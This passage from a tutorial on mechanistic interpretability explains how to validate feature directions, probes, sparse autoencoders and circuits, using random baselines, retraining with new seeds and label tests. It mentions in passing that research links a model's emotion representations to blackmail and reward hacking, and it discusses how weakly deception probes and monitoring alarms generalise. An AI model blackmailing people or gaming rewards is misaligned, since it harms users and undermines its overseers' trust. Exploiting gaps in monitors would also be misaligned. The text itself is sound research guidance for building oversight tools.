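# How to test feature directions and circuits in neural networks before relying on them

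## Feature directions, circuits and the six claims made about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its output. Researchers in the field mostly report either that a direction in the network's internal space represents a concept, such as refusing a request, or that a small set of the network's parts carries out a task, such as adding two numbers. Developers would like to use both kinds of finding, for instance to monitor a model for signs of deception or to change one behaviour without affecting the rest. How far a finding can be relied on depends on what the researchers tested, which a one-sentence summary often leaves out.

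In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues report "emotion vectors" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from their employer Anthropic. These vectors are directions for 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "afraid" and "desperate". The "desperate" direction responds when a user writes about an eviction notice and lost savings, although the message never contains the word. The researchers also report that such representations influence how often the model resorts to blackmail or reward hacking, which means meeting the literal terms of a test without doing the intended task. A company that runs the model as an autonomous agent might consider building an alarm that pauses the agent whenever the "desperate" reading rises.

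### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one point inside it while processing an input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers look above all at the residual stream: one running list of numbers per token, which passes from layer to layer. Each layer adds to it twice. First its attention heads, several of them in parallel, bring in information from other tokens in the text. Then its MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the list at each token separately. Both add their output to what is already there, so the stream after layer L is a plain sum:

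h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the token's starting list, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of each layer's two parts. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this view central because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from single components.

A list of 2,304 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Researchers turned from single neurons to directions because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts share neurons. If a concept has its own direction v, the projection of an activation h onto v (the sum of the products of matching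 entries) measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that a concept has its own direction as an approximation that holds in some settings, and list concepts whose representation is curved or spread over several subspaces.

There are three common ways to find a direction. The simplest is the difference of means:

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

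If activations had only two entries, with an average of (5, 2) on desperate passages and (1, 2) on the others, v would be (4, 0). In a version of this method, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories per emotion, averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token on, and subtracted the average over all emotions. Anything else that differs on average between the two sets of text also ends up in v. The researchers found that unrelated properties of a text sometimes changed the readings, so they collected emotionally neutral transcripts, worked out the main axes along which activations vary there, and removed those axes from the vectors. They say some confounds probably remain.

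A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a score w·h + b and reports the concept as present when the score is above zero. Training adjusts w and b until the scores separate labelled examples, and w then serves as the direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that many choices of w can reach the same accuracy, so high accuracy does not single out one direction.

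Both of these methods start from a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_m·d_m, with few z_j above zero

The d_j are the learned directions, and each z_j is the strength of one of them on this input. Standard training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the z_j, which pushes most of them to zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the dictionary for one layer of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 directions, 32 for every number in the activation, and the team set between 80 and 320 of them to be active at a time. Training does not name the directions, so somebody has to read the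 passages on which a direction is active and decide what to call it. Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries they had held at or near random values scored almost as well on the usual tests as fully trained ones.

### Changing the network to see what happens

All three methods yield correlations. To learn whether a direction or component affects the output, researchers interfere with it.

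Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their vectors this way. They wrote 64 activities, from formatting spreadsheets to defrauding the elderly, asked the model to choose between them in pairs, and converted the choices into Elo scores, as used to rate chess players. Without steering, an activity's score correlated positively with its reading on the "blissful" direction (0.71) and negatively with its reading on "hostile" (−0.74). They then steered on half of the activities, adding vectors half as long as a typical residual-stream activation. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 directions they tried, a direction's correlation with the scores before steering predicted the size of its steering effect well (0.85), which is better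 evidence than a single successful steering result.

The size of a steering effect is harder to interpret than its sign. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), emotion steering worked in the expected direction in all nine small models. But at similar steering strengths, the target emotion's activation changed by less than 20 in one model and more than 7,500 in another. Most of that variation came from differences in the geometry of the models' activations, and little of it from how strongly the models represent emotion.

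Ablation instead removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average or its value on another input. The choice matters because later layers may depend on the component's usual output as a kind of constant, in which case setting it to zero disrupts more than the researcher intended.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. It needs a pair of inputs that differ in one respect, and the task on which researchers have practised it most supplies such pairs easily. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". The name for this is indirect object identification, or IOI. Now run the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names, save the output of one attention head, and insert it into the run on the original. If "Mary" loses ground, that head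 was carrying something the answer needed. (Later sections deal with patches that mislead.)

### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. The best-known example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The paper measured performance by logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate next token, and the paper subtracted the score for the wrong name ("John") from the score for the right one ("Mary"). The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them. This test is lenient because it compares only two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which used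 its own prompts and scoring, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model.

Working backwards from the output with a form of patching that follows chosen routes between components, Wang and colleagues arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. Three classes do most of the explaining:

1. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and register that this name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence and reduce the weight that later heads place on "John".
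3. Name mover heads, also at the end, therefore draw mainly on "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The other four classes include heads that help detect the repetition, heads that make the right answer less likely, and backup heads that take over the copying when the researchers ablate the name movers.

To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how well the task survives. Wang and colleagues replaced each outside head with its average over sentences that keep the grammar but contain three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who and leaves the rest. The usual summary of such a check is faithfulness, the share of the full network's task performance that the circuit alone reproduces. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the formula now in common use:

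faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the performance measure, often the logit difference. Its value is m(full) for the intact network, m(C) for the circuit alone, and m(empty) for the network with every component ablated. Suppose the intact network scores 4.0, the fully ablated network 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80. Discovery methods usually stop adding components at about this level.

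Faithfulness has no upper limit, although it looks like a percentage. A circuit that scored 4.35 in this example would have a faithfulness of 1.1. This can happen when the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer, so a value above 1 means that the circuit behaves differently from the network it is meant to explain. The value falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty network. Papers also calculate faithfulness in different ways. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit reaches 87% of the model's performance, but they based this on the gap between circuit and model (0.46 out of 3.56) without subtracting the empty network's score. A later section discusses problems since found with this circuit on other prompts.

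### Six claims

"This direction represents desperation" sounds like one statement. It can mean any of six, and the same six apply to circuits.

| Claim | What it asserts | For the "desperate" alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | An observer can decode the concept from the activations | The reading separates desperate passages from calm ones |
| Labelled | The name fits | The reading follows desperation, and not talk of money or short sentences |
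| Used | The model depends on it | Removing the direction changes what the agent does |
| General | It holds on new inputs | The reading works in long coding jobs as it does in one-paragraph stories |
| Specific | It affects little else | Suppressing the direction leaves other behaviour as it was |
| Unique | No rival account fits as well | No second direction explains the same behaviour equally well |

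A direction can meet a later claim without meeting every earlier one. For example, a direction can be used and carry the wrong name, because steering along it would change behaviour whatever it was called. For the emotion vectors, the evidence above is strong for "readable", decent for "labelled" and only partial for "used". One check of the name changed only the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol, and the readings shifted as the dose became dangerous. The steering experiment shows that a large added push changes the model's choices between activities, but showing that the undisturbed model relies on the direction would require removing it. An alarm on a coding agent depends most on "labelled" and "general", and the short stories and preference questions are not much like the agent's work.

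Each of the later claims can fail while the earlier ones hold. A direction that separates honest from dishonest statements could just as well be labelled "formality" if the honest examples were also the formal ones. Joshi and colleagues use this case to argue that a label belongs to a direction together with its examples. The evidence on deception probes is discouraging for the claim "general". In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), picking the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved detection by only 0.032 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Matching probes to the kind of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. The claim "specific" fails for many circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani ablated circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks. With one standard discovery method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on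 that task by just 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks did. On the claim "unique", Barez and colleagues note that a direction that switches refusal on and off need not be the only way a model represents refusal, or the whole of that representation.

The most common mistake is to assume that a network uses a concept because a probe can read it. For example, a probe predicts a concept with high accuracy, and researchers conclude that "the model encodes" the concept. Joshi and colleagues object that the accuracy shows only that some direction predicts the concept. The network may compute the output without using that direction, and the probe may be detecting a by-product of something else.

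*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could often predict the correct answer from a model's activations when the model itself had answered wrongly. The researchers collected trials on which the model had named the wrong candidate, and trained the probe on its final-layer activations to predict the right one. In one condition the probe was correct 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. A high probe score therefore doesn't establish that a model uses the information the probe finds. To support the claim that it does, a researcher would have to change the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answer changes too.

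## Comparing a feature with random baselines and repeated training

Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with chance, which is easy to beat. A network computes its activations from its input, so they carry information about that input even if the network has learned nothing, and a wide enough search will find some of it. A harder test is to run the same analysis on a system that cannot contain what the researcher claims to have found. Researchers can also retrain an SAE and check whether the same feature appears again.

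### Running the analysis on a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had no language training, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, each labeled as positive or negative. They averaged the activations over each sentence and computed each layer's principal components, the axes along which its activations vary most. Some of these components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no relation. A simple probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences not used to train it.

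A large number of tests will produce correlations like these by chance. Suppose an analysis covers 12 layers with 20 components each, for a total of 240 tests. Even if no component is related to sentiment, about 12 (240 × 0.05) will pass p < 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.0002 (0.05 / 240). With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to pass the uncorrected threshold, while the corrected one requires about 0.21. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it only limits the expected share of false results among those reported. The researchers deliberately left out any correction to show what a careless analysis returns, and they don't expect their correlations to remain significant after correction.

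The probe probably succeeds because positive and negative reviews use different words. A random network scrambles those words into long lists of numbers but preserves information about which words occurred, so a probe can learn that some patterns go with "wonderful" and others with "dull". The network contributes only the scrambling, and the probe itself learns the link to sentiment. Correcting for multiple tests won't remove a result like this, because it probably isn't due to chance.

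The remedy is to repeat the analysis on many random networks with the same architecture and see where the real network falls among them:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none of 20 does, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 random networks are just enough for the usual threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0002 would take at least 4,799. Researchers can avoid needing so many by repeating the search in each random network. A researcher who reports the best of 240 components can compare it with the best of 240 in each random network, and one p-value then covers the whole search. For the same reason, the repetition should include every choice the researcher made after looking at results, such as which layer to report.

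### Effect sizes and the choice of baseline

The p-value should come with an effect size, measured as the gain over the random networks. In a larger version of the sentiment test, with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. BERT may well represent sentiment, but a linear probe on averaged activations could not show it here, presumably because such a probe can get most of its accuracy from the words alone.

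A test of geography in Pythia-160m, a small open model, gave a different result. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names. Their random baseline kept the model's trained embeddings, the lists of numbers it assigns to tokens before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After passing through random layers, they still accounted for about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, the trained model's lead was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores. This is overwhelming statistical support for the claim that the layers add some spatial information, but a p-value would not show that much of the geography could already be read from the embeddings.

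The geography test would have answered a different question if the researchers had randomised the embeddings too. Which baseline is right depends on the claim:

| Baseline | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Could the method reach this score with meaningless labels? |
| Random directions of equal length | The network, the inputs and the size of the change | Would any change of this size have the same effect? |
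| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the inputs | Did the finding require any training? |
| Random layers above trained embeddings | The architecture, the inputs and the embeddings | Do the layers add to what the embeddings already contain? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture, the inputs and early learning | Did the finding appear when the behaviour did? |

Shuffled labels are the weakest of these baselines. They detect a probe that memorises its training examples, but a probe on the random BERT would pass because the words predict the true labels.

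Comparisons with random directions matter most in steering experiments. In the experiment on Claude's emotion vectors, the vectors added were large enough that they might have disturbed the model's choices regardless of their direction. Repeating the experiment with a hundred random vectors of the same length would measure how much of the effect comes from this general disturbance.

A partly trained checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. If a direction can be read just as well from a checkpoint that still fails the task, it is unlikely to explain how the finished model succeeds.

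Few of these baselines are expensive. Shuffling labels needs no further run of the model, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends re-randomising only the block of layers under study, at the cost of about one run. (The same logic applies to circuits, where the comparison is with random sets of components; a later section covers it.)

### Four kinds of error

A random baseline does not catch every mistake. The researchers behind the BERT experiment distinguish four kinds of error, which need different remedies.

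Estimation error means that the result would change with another sample, seed or reasonable setting. Running multiple tests without correcting for them also counts as estimation error. More data, repeated runs and corrections for multiple tests reduce this error.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen form fits badly. For example, if the network represents a concept along a curve, the best straight direction will fit poorly. A large error that remains after the search has found its best answer is a sign of misspecification, so the researchers ask that papers include this error.

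Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper gives a small example in which a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If B is set to zero, the output still equals X, so the circuit "A alone" is perfectly faithful. The circuit "B alone" is equally faithful and just as small. More data can't decide between them because neither makes any errors, and a preference for simplicity can't because they are the same size. Other interventions show that both accounts are wrong. When A is set to 1 while X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the account in which only B matters predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the account in which only A matters, so both nodes belong in the explanation. Real networks often contain redundant routes like these, and nobody knows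 in advance which intervention will separate them.

The last kind of error is measuring something other than what the claim is about, such as concluding that a network uses information because it can be read from the network's activations. The random BERT example involves both this error and estimation error. Baselines catch much of this kind of error. A network with random weights computes nothing about sentiment, so if it scores well on a measure, that measure can't be tracking how a network computes sentiment.

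Estimation error can undermine all six claims, and non-identifiability rules out the claim of uniqueness. The researchers consider non-identifiability the deepest of the four problems because standard statistical precautions do not address it.

### Sparse autoencoders against partly random ones

SAEs create unusually many chances for error because a dictionary can hold tens of thousands of directions and nobody knows a language model's true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore began with artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which no one knows in practice.

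Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction reproduces. Recovery depends on the cosine similarity between each true direction and the nearest learned one, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In the more realistic setting, some features were active on one activation in 16 and others on one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, recovered 43% of the true features. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%, which shows that the task can be solved, but BatchTopK found a match above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance.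 Because there are so many directions in so few dimensions, many different combinations of them add up to nearly the same activation, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions.

The synthetic features were independent of one another, unlike real concepts. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best, and the other designs again reconstructed well but recovered the features poorly.

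Real activations come with no list of true features to check against, so the team built baselines by holding parts of the SAE at random values. An SAE's encoder computes the strengths z_j, and its decoder holds the directions d_j. With a frozen decoder, the directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns. With a frozen encoder, the patterns of activity stay random while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn. In the soft-frozen version, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

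The team compared these with fully trained SAEs on the tests that researchers normally use:

- For interpretability, one language model describes a feature from the passages that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 further passages activate it. The score is the accuracy.
- For probing, a classifier has to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the single feature that separates the examples best.
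- For causal editing, the researchers swap feature values between two subjects, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French. The score averages the success of the intended change with the preservation of everything else.

The headline scores are close. Partly random dictionaries reached 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures do not all come from the same baseline, however. The results for the BatchTopK design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds, show the differences:

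| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder produced the tie in editing, but an obvious objection is that this baseline is not very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore give each dictionary entry an overlap of 0.6 with a real concept, about 30 times what chance would give, and the encoder can learn when to use that entry.

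Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline cannot find real features, because the probability that a given true direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any random starting direction is below 10^−315. Their calculation rules out a close match, but the baseline could still match real features partially, which is enough for the objection to hold. They also raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which still allows an overlap of 0.31 with a true direction, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

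The strictly frozen baselines are better evidence, and they do clearly worse on editing. At this layer the BatchTopK versions scored between 0.40 and 0.64, depending on which half the team froze and how they drew the random values. These scores also need a baseline, because one frozen dictionary for Llama-3-8B scored 0.485 on editing even though it explained none of the variance and probed at exactly chance. The likely reason is that an edit which changes nothing gets full marks for preserving everything else. If doing nothing scores about 0.5, a frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than that, while a trained SAE's 0.72 is a real improvement. The near-ties at the other two sites the team tested, where trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, are then weak evidence about random dictionaries.

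The objection applies less to the probing result, where an SAE with a strictly frozen decoder scored within 0.03 of a fully trained one. But probing uses the strengths z_j, and the encoder that computes them is still trained when the decoder is frozen. A frozen encoder is a fairer baseline because its patterns of activity are random. It scored 0.64, where chance is 0.50, so it achieved a little over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. Among tens of thousands of random patterns, some will track a news topic or a programming language by accident.

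Soft-frozen dictionaries scored nearly as well as BatchTopK on interpretability (0.88 against 0.90). With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, but that is still a lot of convincing descriptions for features whose activity is a random projection.

Across all the layers and models with repeated seeds, trained SAEs significantly beat the frozen ones in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore helps, and some of the ties may be differences too small to detect with three seeds per comparison. A safer conclusion is that a good score on any of these tests is not enough to validate a dictionary. The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and recommends training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure.

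The comparison also depends on how the researcher draws the random values. A frozen decoder explained 43% of the variance when its directions were sampled uniformly from all directions, and 57% when they followed the distribution of the real activations, so a baseline that ignores this distribution is easier to beat.

### Training again with another seed

An SAE's weights start at random values that depend on the seed. If a feature reflects the language model rather than one SAE training run, a second SAE trained from a different seed should learn it too.

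Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, varying only the starting values. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share to around 8% but no further.

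Stable and unstable features differ in content. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned a substring (a fragment of a word) 39% of the time, against 11% for stable ones. Descriptions of stable features mentioned a phrase 32% of the time, against 4% for unstable ones. The stable features also account for most of the reconstruction. Unstable features are active less often, so the team removed four of them for every stable one to even out the comparison. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction of activations and GPT-2's next-token predictions.

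The geometry of the unstable features suggests that they are not just noise. Together they occupy a smaller part of the activation space than the stable features do, and it is largely the same part in every run. The main axes of the unstable features in one SAE describe the unstable features of another nearly as well as the second SAE's own axes do. Similarly, positions in a field can be described using north and east or using northeast and northwest. Both pairs cover the whole field, although no axis in one pair matches an axis in the other. SAEs trained from different seeds seem to learn unstable features that cover the same part of the activation space along different axes.

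Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether crowding features into a small subspace could make them unstable. They built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, placing 80 freely and confining the other 20 to a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run but the 20 only about a quarter of the time, even though they did recover structure in the plane. This shows that crowding is enough to make features unstable, although the team acknowledges that not every unstable feature in a real SAE necessarily arises this way. A researcher whose feature fails to recur can therefore claim only that the network may well represent something in that region, because the particular direction and its name are partly products of the seed.

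Recurrence also distinguished a trained network from a random one better than automatic descriptions did. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that recurred across training runs fell sharply, but the descriptions could still score highly.

A feature can recur across training runs and still be wrong, because a method can produce the same error each time. In this study, 3.4% of JumpReLU SAE features were unstable, compared with 9.8% for TopK at similar sparsity. Yet TopK was much better at recovering true features in the synthetic tests of Korznikov and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the settings differ, but it is still a reason not to choose an SAE by its stability alone.

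Two features with similar directions can still have different effects, because they can be active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two image-processing networks. Li paired each sampled feature with its closest counterpart in an SAE from another seed, removed each in turn, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the dictionary size. None passed when the partner came from an SAE with random directions, or when Li shuffled the partners.

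Most failures were predictable from what the two features add at the layer where the researcher removes them. The relative squared difference there is

error = 1 + r² − 2·r·c·ρ

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ the cosine between the features' strengths across inputs, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. Take two features of equal strength (r = 1) with nearly identical directions (c = 0.96) and fairly similar activity (ρ = 0.9). The error is 2 − 1.73 = 0.27, which narrowly misses the limit of 0.25. Whatever the value of r, the error can't be lower than 1 − (cρ)², so a pair needs c·ρ of at least 0.87 to pass. A match at the cosine of 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues accept would have an error of at least 0.51. "Stable" in their sense therefore means that something similar returns, and a researcher who plans to remove a feature should check the stricter condition.

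A difference of means has no random initialization, so changing the seed has no effect. The equivalent test is to recompute the direction from a new sample of examples, or from a new set written by someone else, and measure the cosine similarity between the versions.

### Structure in the data and structure in the model

A feature can score better than random baselines and reappear with every training seed even if the model doesn't use it in its computation. Activations depend on the inputs as well as the network, so the feature may only reflect patterns in the inputs.

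Suppose a network estimates a house's heating bill from its floor area and, in a separate computation, the number of smoke alarms it needs from the number of rooms. Larger houses tend to have more rooms, so the two inputs are correlated and the activations vary mainly along one axis. An analyst who studies the activations will find this axis and call it "house size". That describes the activations accurately, but no later step combines area with rooms. The network therefore does not use a house-size variable, and an explanation of how it works should not include one.

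The sparsity penalty in SAE training can also lead an SAE to learn combinations of features that the model uses separately. Suppose activations vary by language (French or English) and by tone (formal or casual). A dictionary with one entry for each language and each tone needs two active entries per text. A dictionary with entries for "formal French", "casual French" and so on needs only one, so the penalty favours it even if later layers read language and tone separately. The activations of that layer alone don't show whether later layers use the separate features or the combinations.

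Retraining can't show whether the model uses a feature or the feature only reflects the data, since a strong pattern in the data will return with every seed. Shuffling the labels can't show this either, because the pattern is real. A model with random weights is a better baseline because it processes the same data without having learned anything. The collapse of stable features in the random GPT-2 suggests that those in the trained model reflect more than the statistics of the text. But training can preserve or sharpen a pattern that later layers don't use, so a researcher also has to examine those layers, usually by changing the feature and measuring the effect downstream.

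The distinction matters less for some uses than for others. An alarm needs only a reading that tracks the concept, so "house size" would work until the input is a large house with few rooms. A developer who wants to change the model's behaviour through a feature needs one that the model uses.

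## Checking whether a feature's label is right

An alarm built on an SAE feature is only as good as the feature's label. A person or, more often, a language model writes that label after reading the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. (A feature fires when its strength is above zero.)

### Why the strongest examples mislead

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT's final layer by reading the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences opened with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. On novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Any one of these datasets would have supported a confident label, but the three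 labels are unrelated.

The team then mixed the top sentences for 25 neurons with those for 33 random directions and with sentences picked at random. Annotators did not know which sentences were top examples. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets of sentences. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore not evidence that a direction is meaningful. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

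The illusion arises partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so changing the dataset changes the neighbours. Unusual sentences strengthen the illusion. The most atypical 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, although the illusion persisted without them.

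Within a single dataset, for 23–30% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets. SAE features fire on fewer inputs than BERT's neurons and may be easier to name, but their top examples are just as selective a sample.

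### Precision and recall

A label can be wrong because the feature fires without the concept, or because the concept occurs and the feature does not fire. Two numbers measure these errors:

precision = firings on inputs with the concept / all firings

recall = inputs with the concept on which the feature fires / all inputs with the concept

A reader who sees the label "harmful requests" may assume that the feature activates on nearly all harmful requests and on little else. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates.

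To estimate precision, a researcher needs firings from the whole range of strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a protocol worth copying. The model that writes the label gets up to ten of the feature's strongest firings, plus five from each quarter of its nonzero strengths. The test uses different articles, with up to 50 firings spread over the same quarters and 50 random passages where the feature does not fire. A harder version uses passages where the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar direction does. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's.

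*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates the evidence for a label as weak if it consists only of selected examples, and as moderate if the label predicts when the feature fires on unseen examples. For the highest grade, the label must also pass tests on near misses and distinguish the feature from similar ones.

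It helps to write some near misses by hand, which are inputs that resemble the concept but lack it. For the "desperate" direction in Claude, they could include a dry news report about evictions and a cheerful message from someone "desperate to see the new film". It also helps to write inputs that have the concept without its usual vocabulary. How a feature should respond to a change in wording depends on its label. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature for a grammatical pattern should still activate when the words change, while a feature for a particular word need not.

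Good test scores can still mean poor precision in use if the concept is rare. Suppose a feature has a recall of 0.9, fires on 1% of inputs without the concept, and monitors traffic in which 0.1% of inputs contain the concept. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 contain it, and the feature fires on 90 of those. It also fires on 999 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of 1,089 firings are correct, or about 8%. The same feature looks very different at other base rates:

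| Share of inputs with the concept | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the firings to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence requires testing about 3,300 inputs without the concept and finding no false firings. An easier method is to draw firings at random from the traffic the alarm will monitor and count how many fit the label, which measures precision directly.

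Recall is harder to measure because random passages almost never contain a rare concept. If the feature in this example missed half of the cases, about one in 2,000 of the inputs where it stayed at zero would contain the concept. A random sample of 50 such inputs would have about a 2.5% chance of including at least one. Researchers therefore have to collect or write inputs that contain the concept.

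In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features automatically by giving a language model 15 passages on which a feature fired and asking for ten new passages of the same kind. They then measured the share of new passages that made the feature fire, which they call the feature's sensitivity. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the features they examined scored at least 0.9 on the usual labelling test. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

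To check whether the new passages were just bad imitations, annotators compared 62 that had failed to make a feature fire with the feature's real examples, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the new passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for passages that did make the feature fire.

About 6% of well-scored features had poor sensitivity, and the study probably understates the problem. The team excluded rare features and those that did not fire on shortened passages, which together removed 79% of the features in the widest dictionaries. Sensitivity is also narrower than the recall of a label. If a feature fires only on requests for bomb-making instructions, the new passages will all be about bombs, and the feature can score 1.0 while missing every other harmful request.

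### Feature absorption

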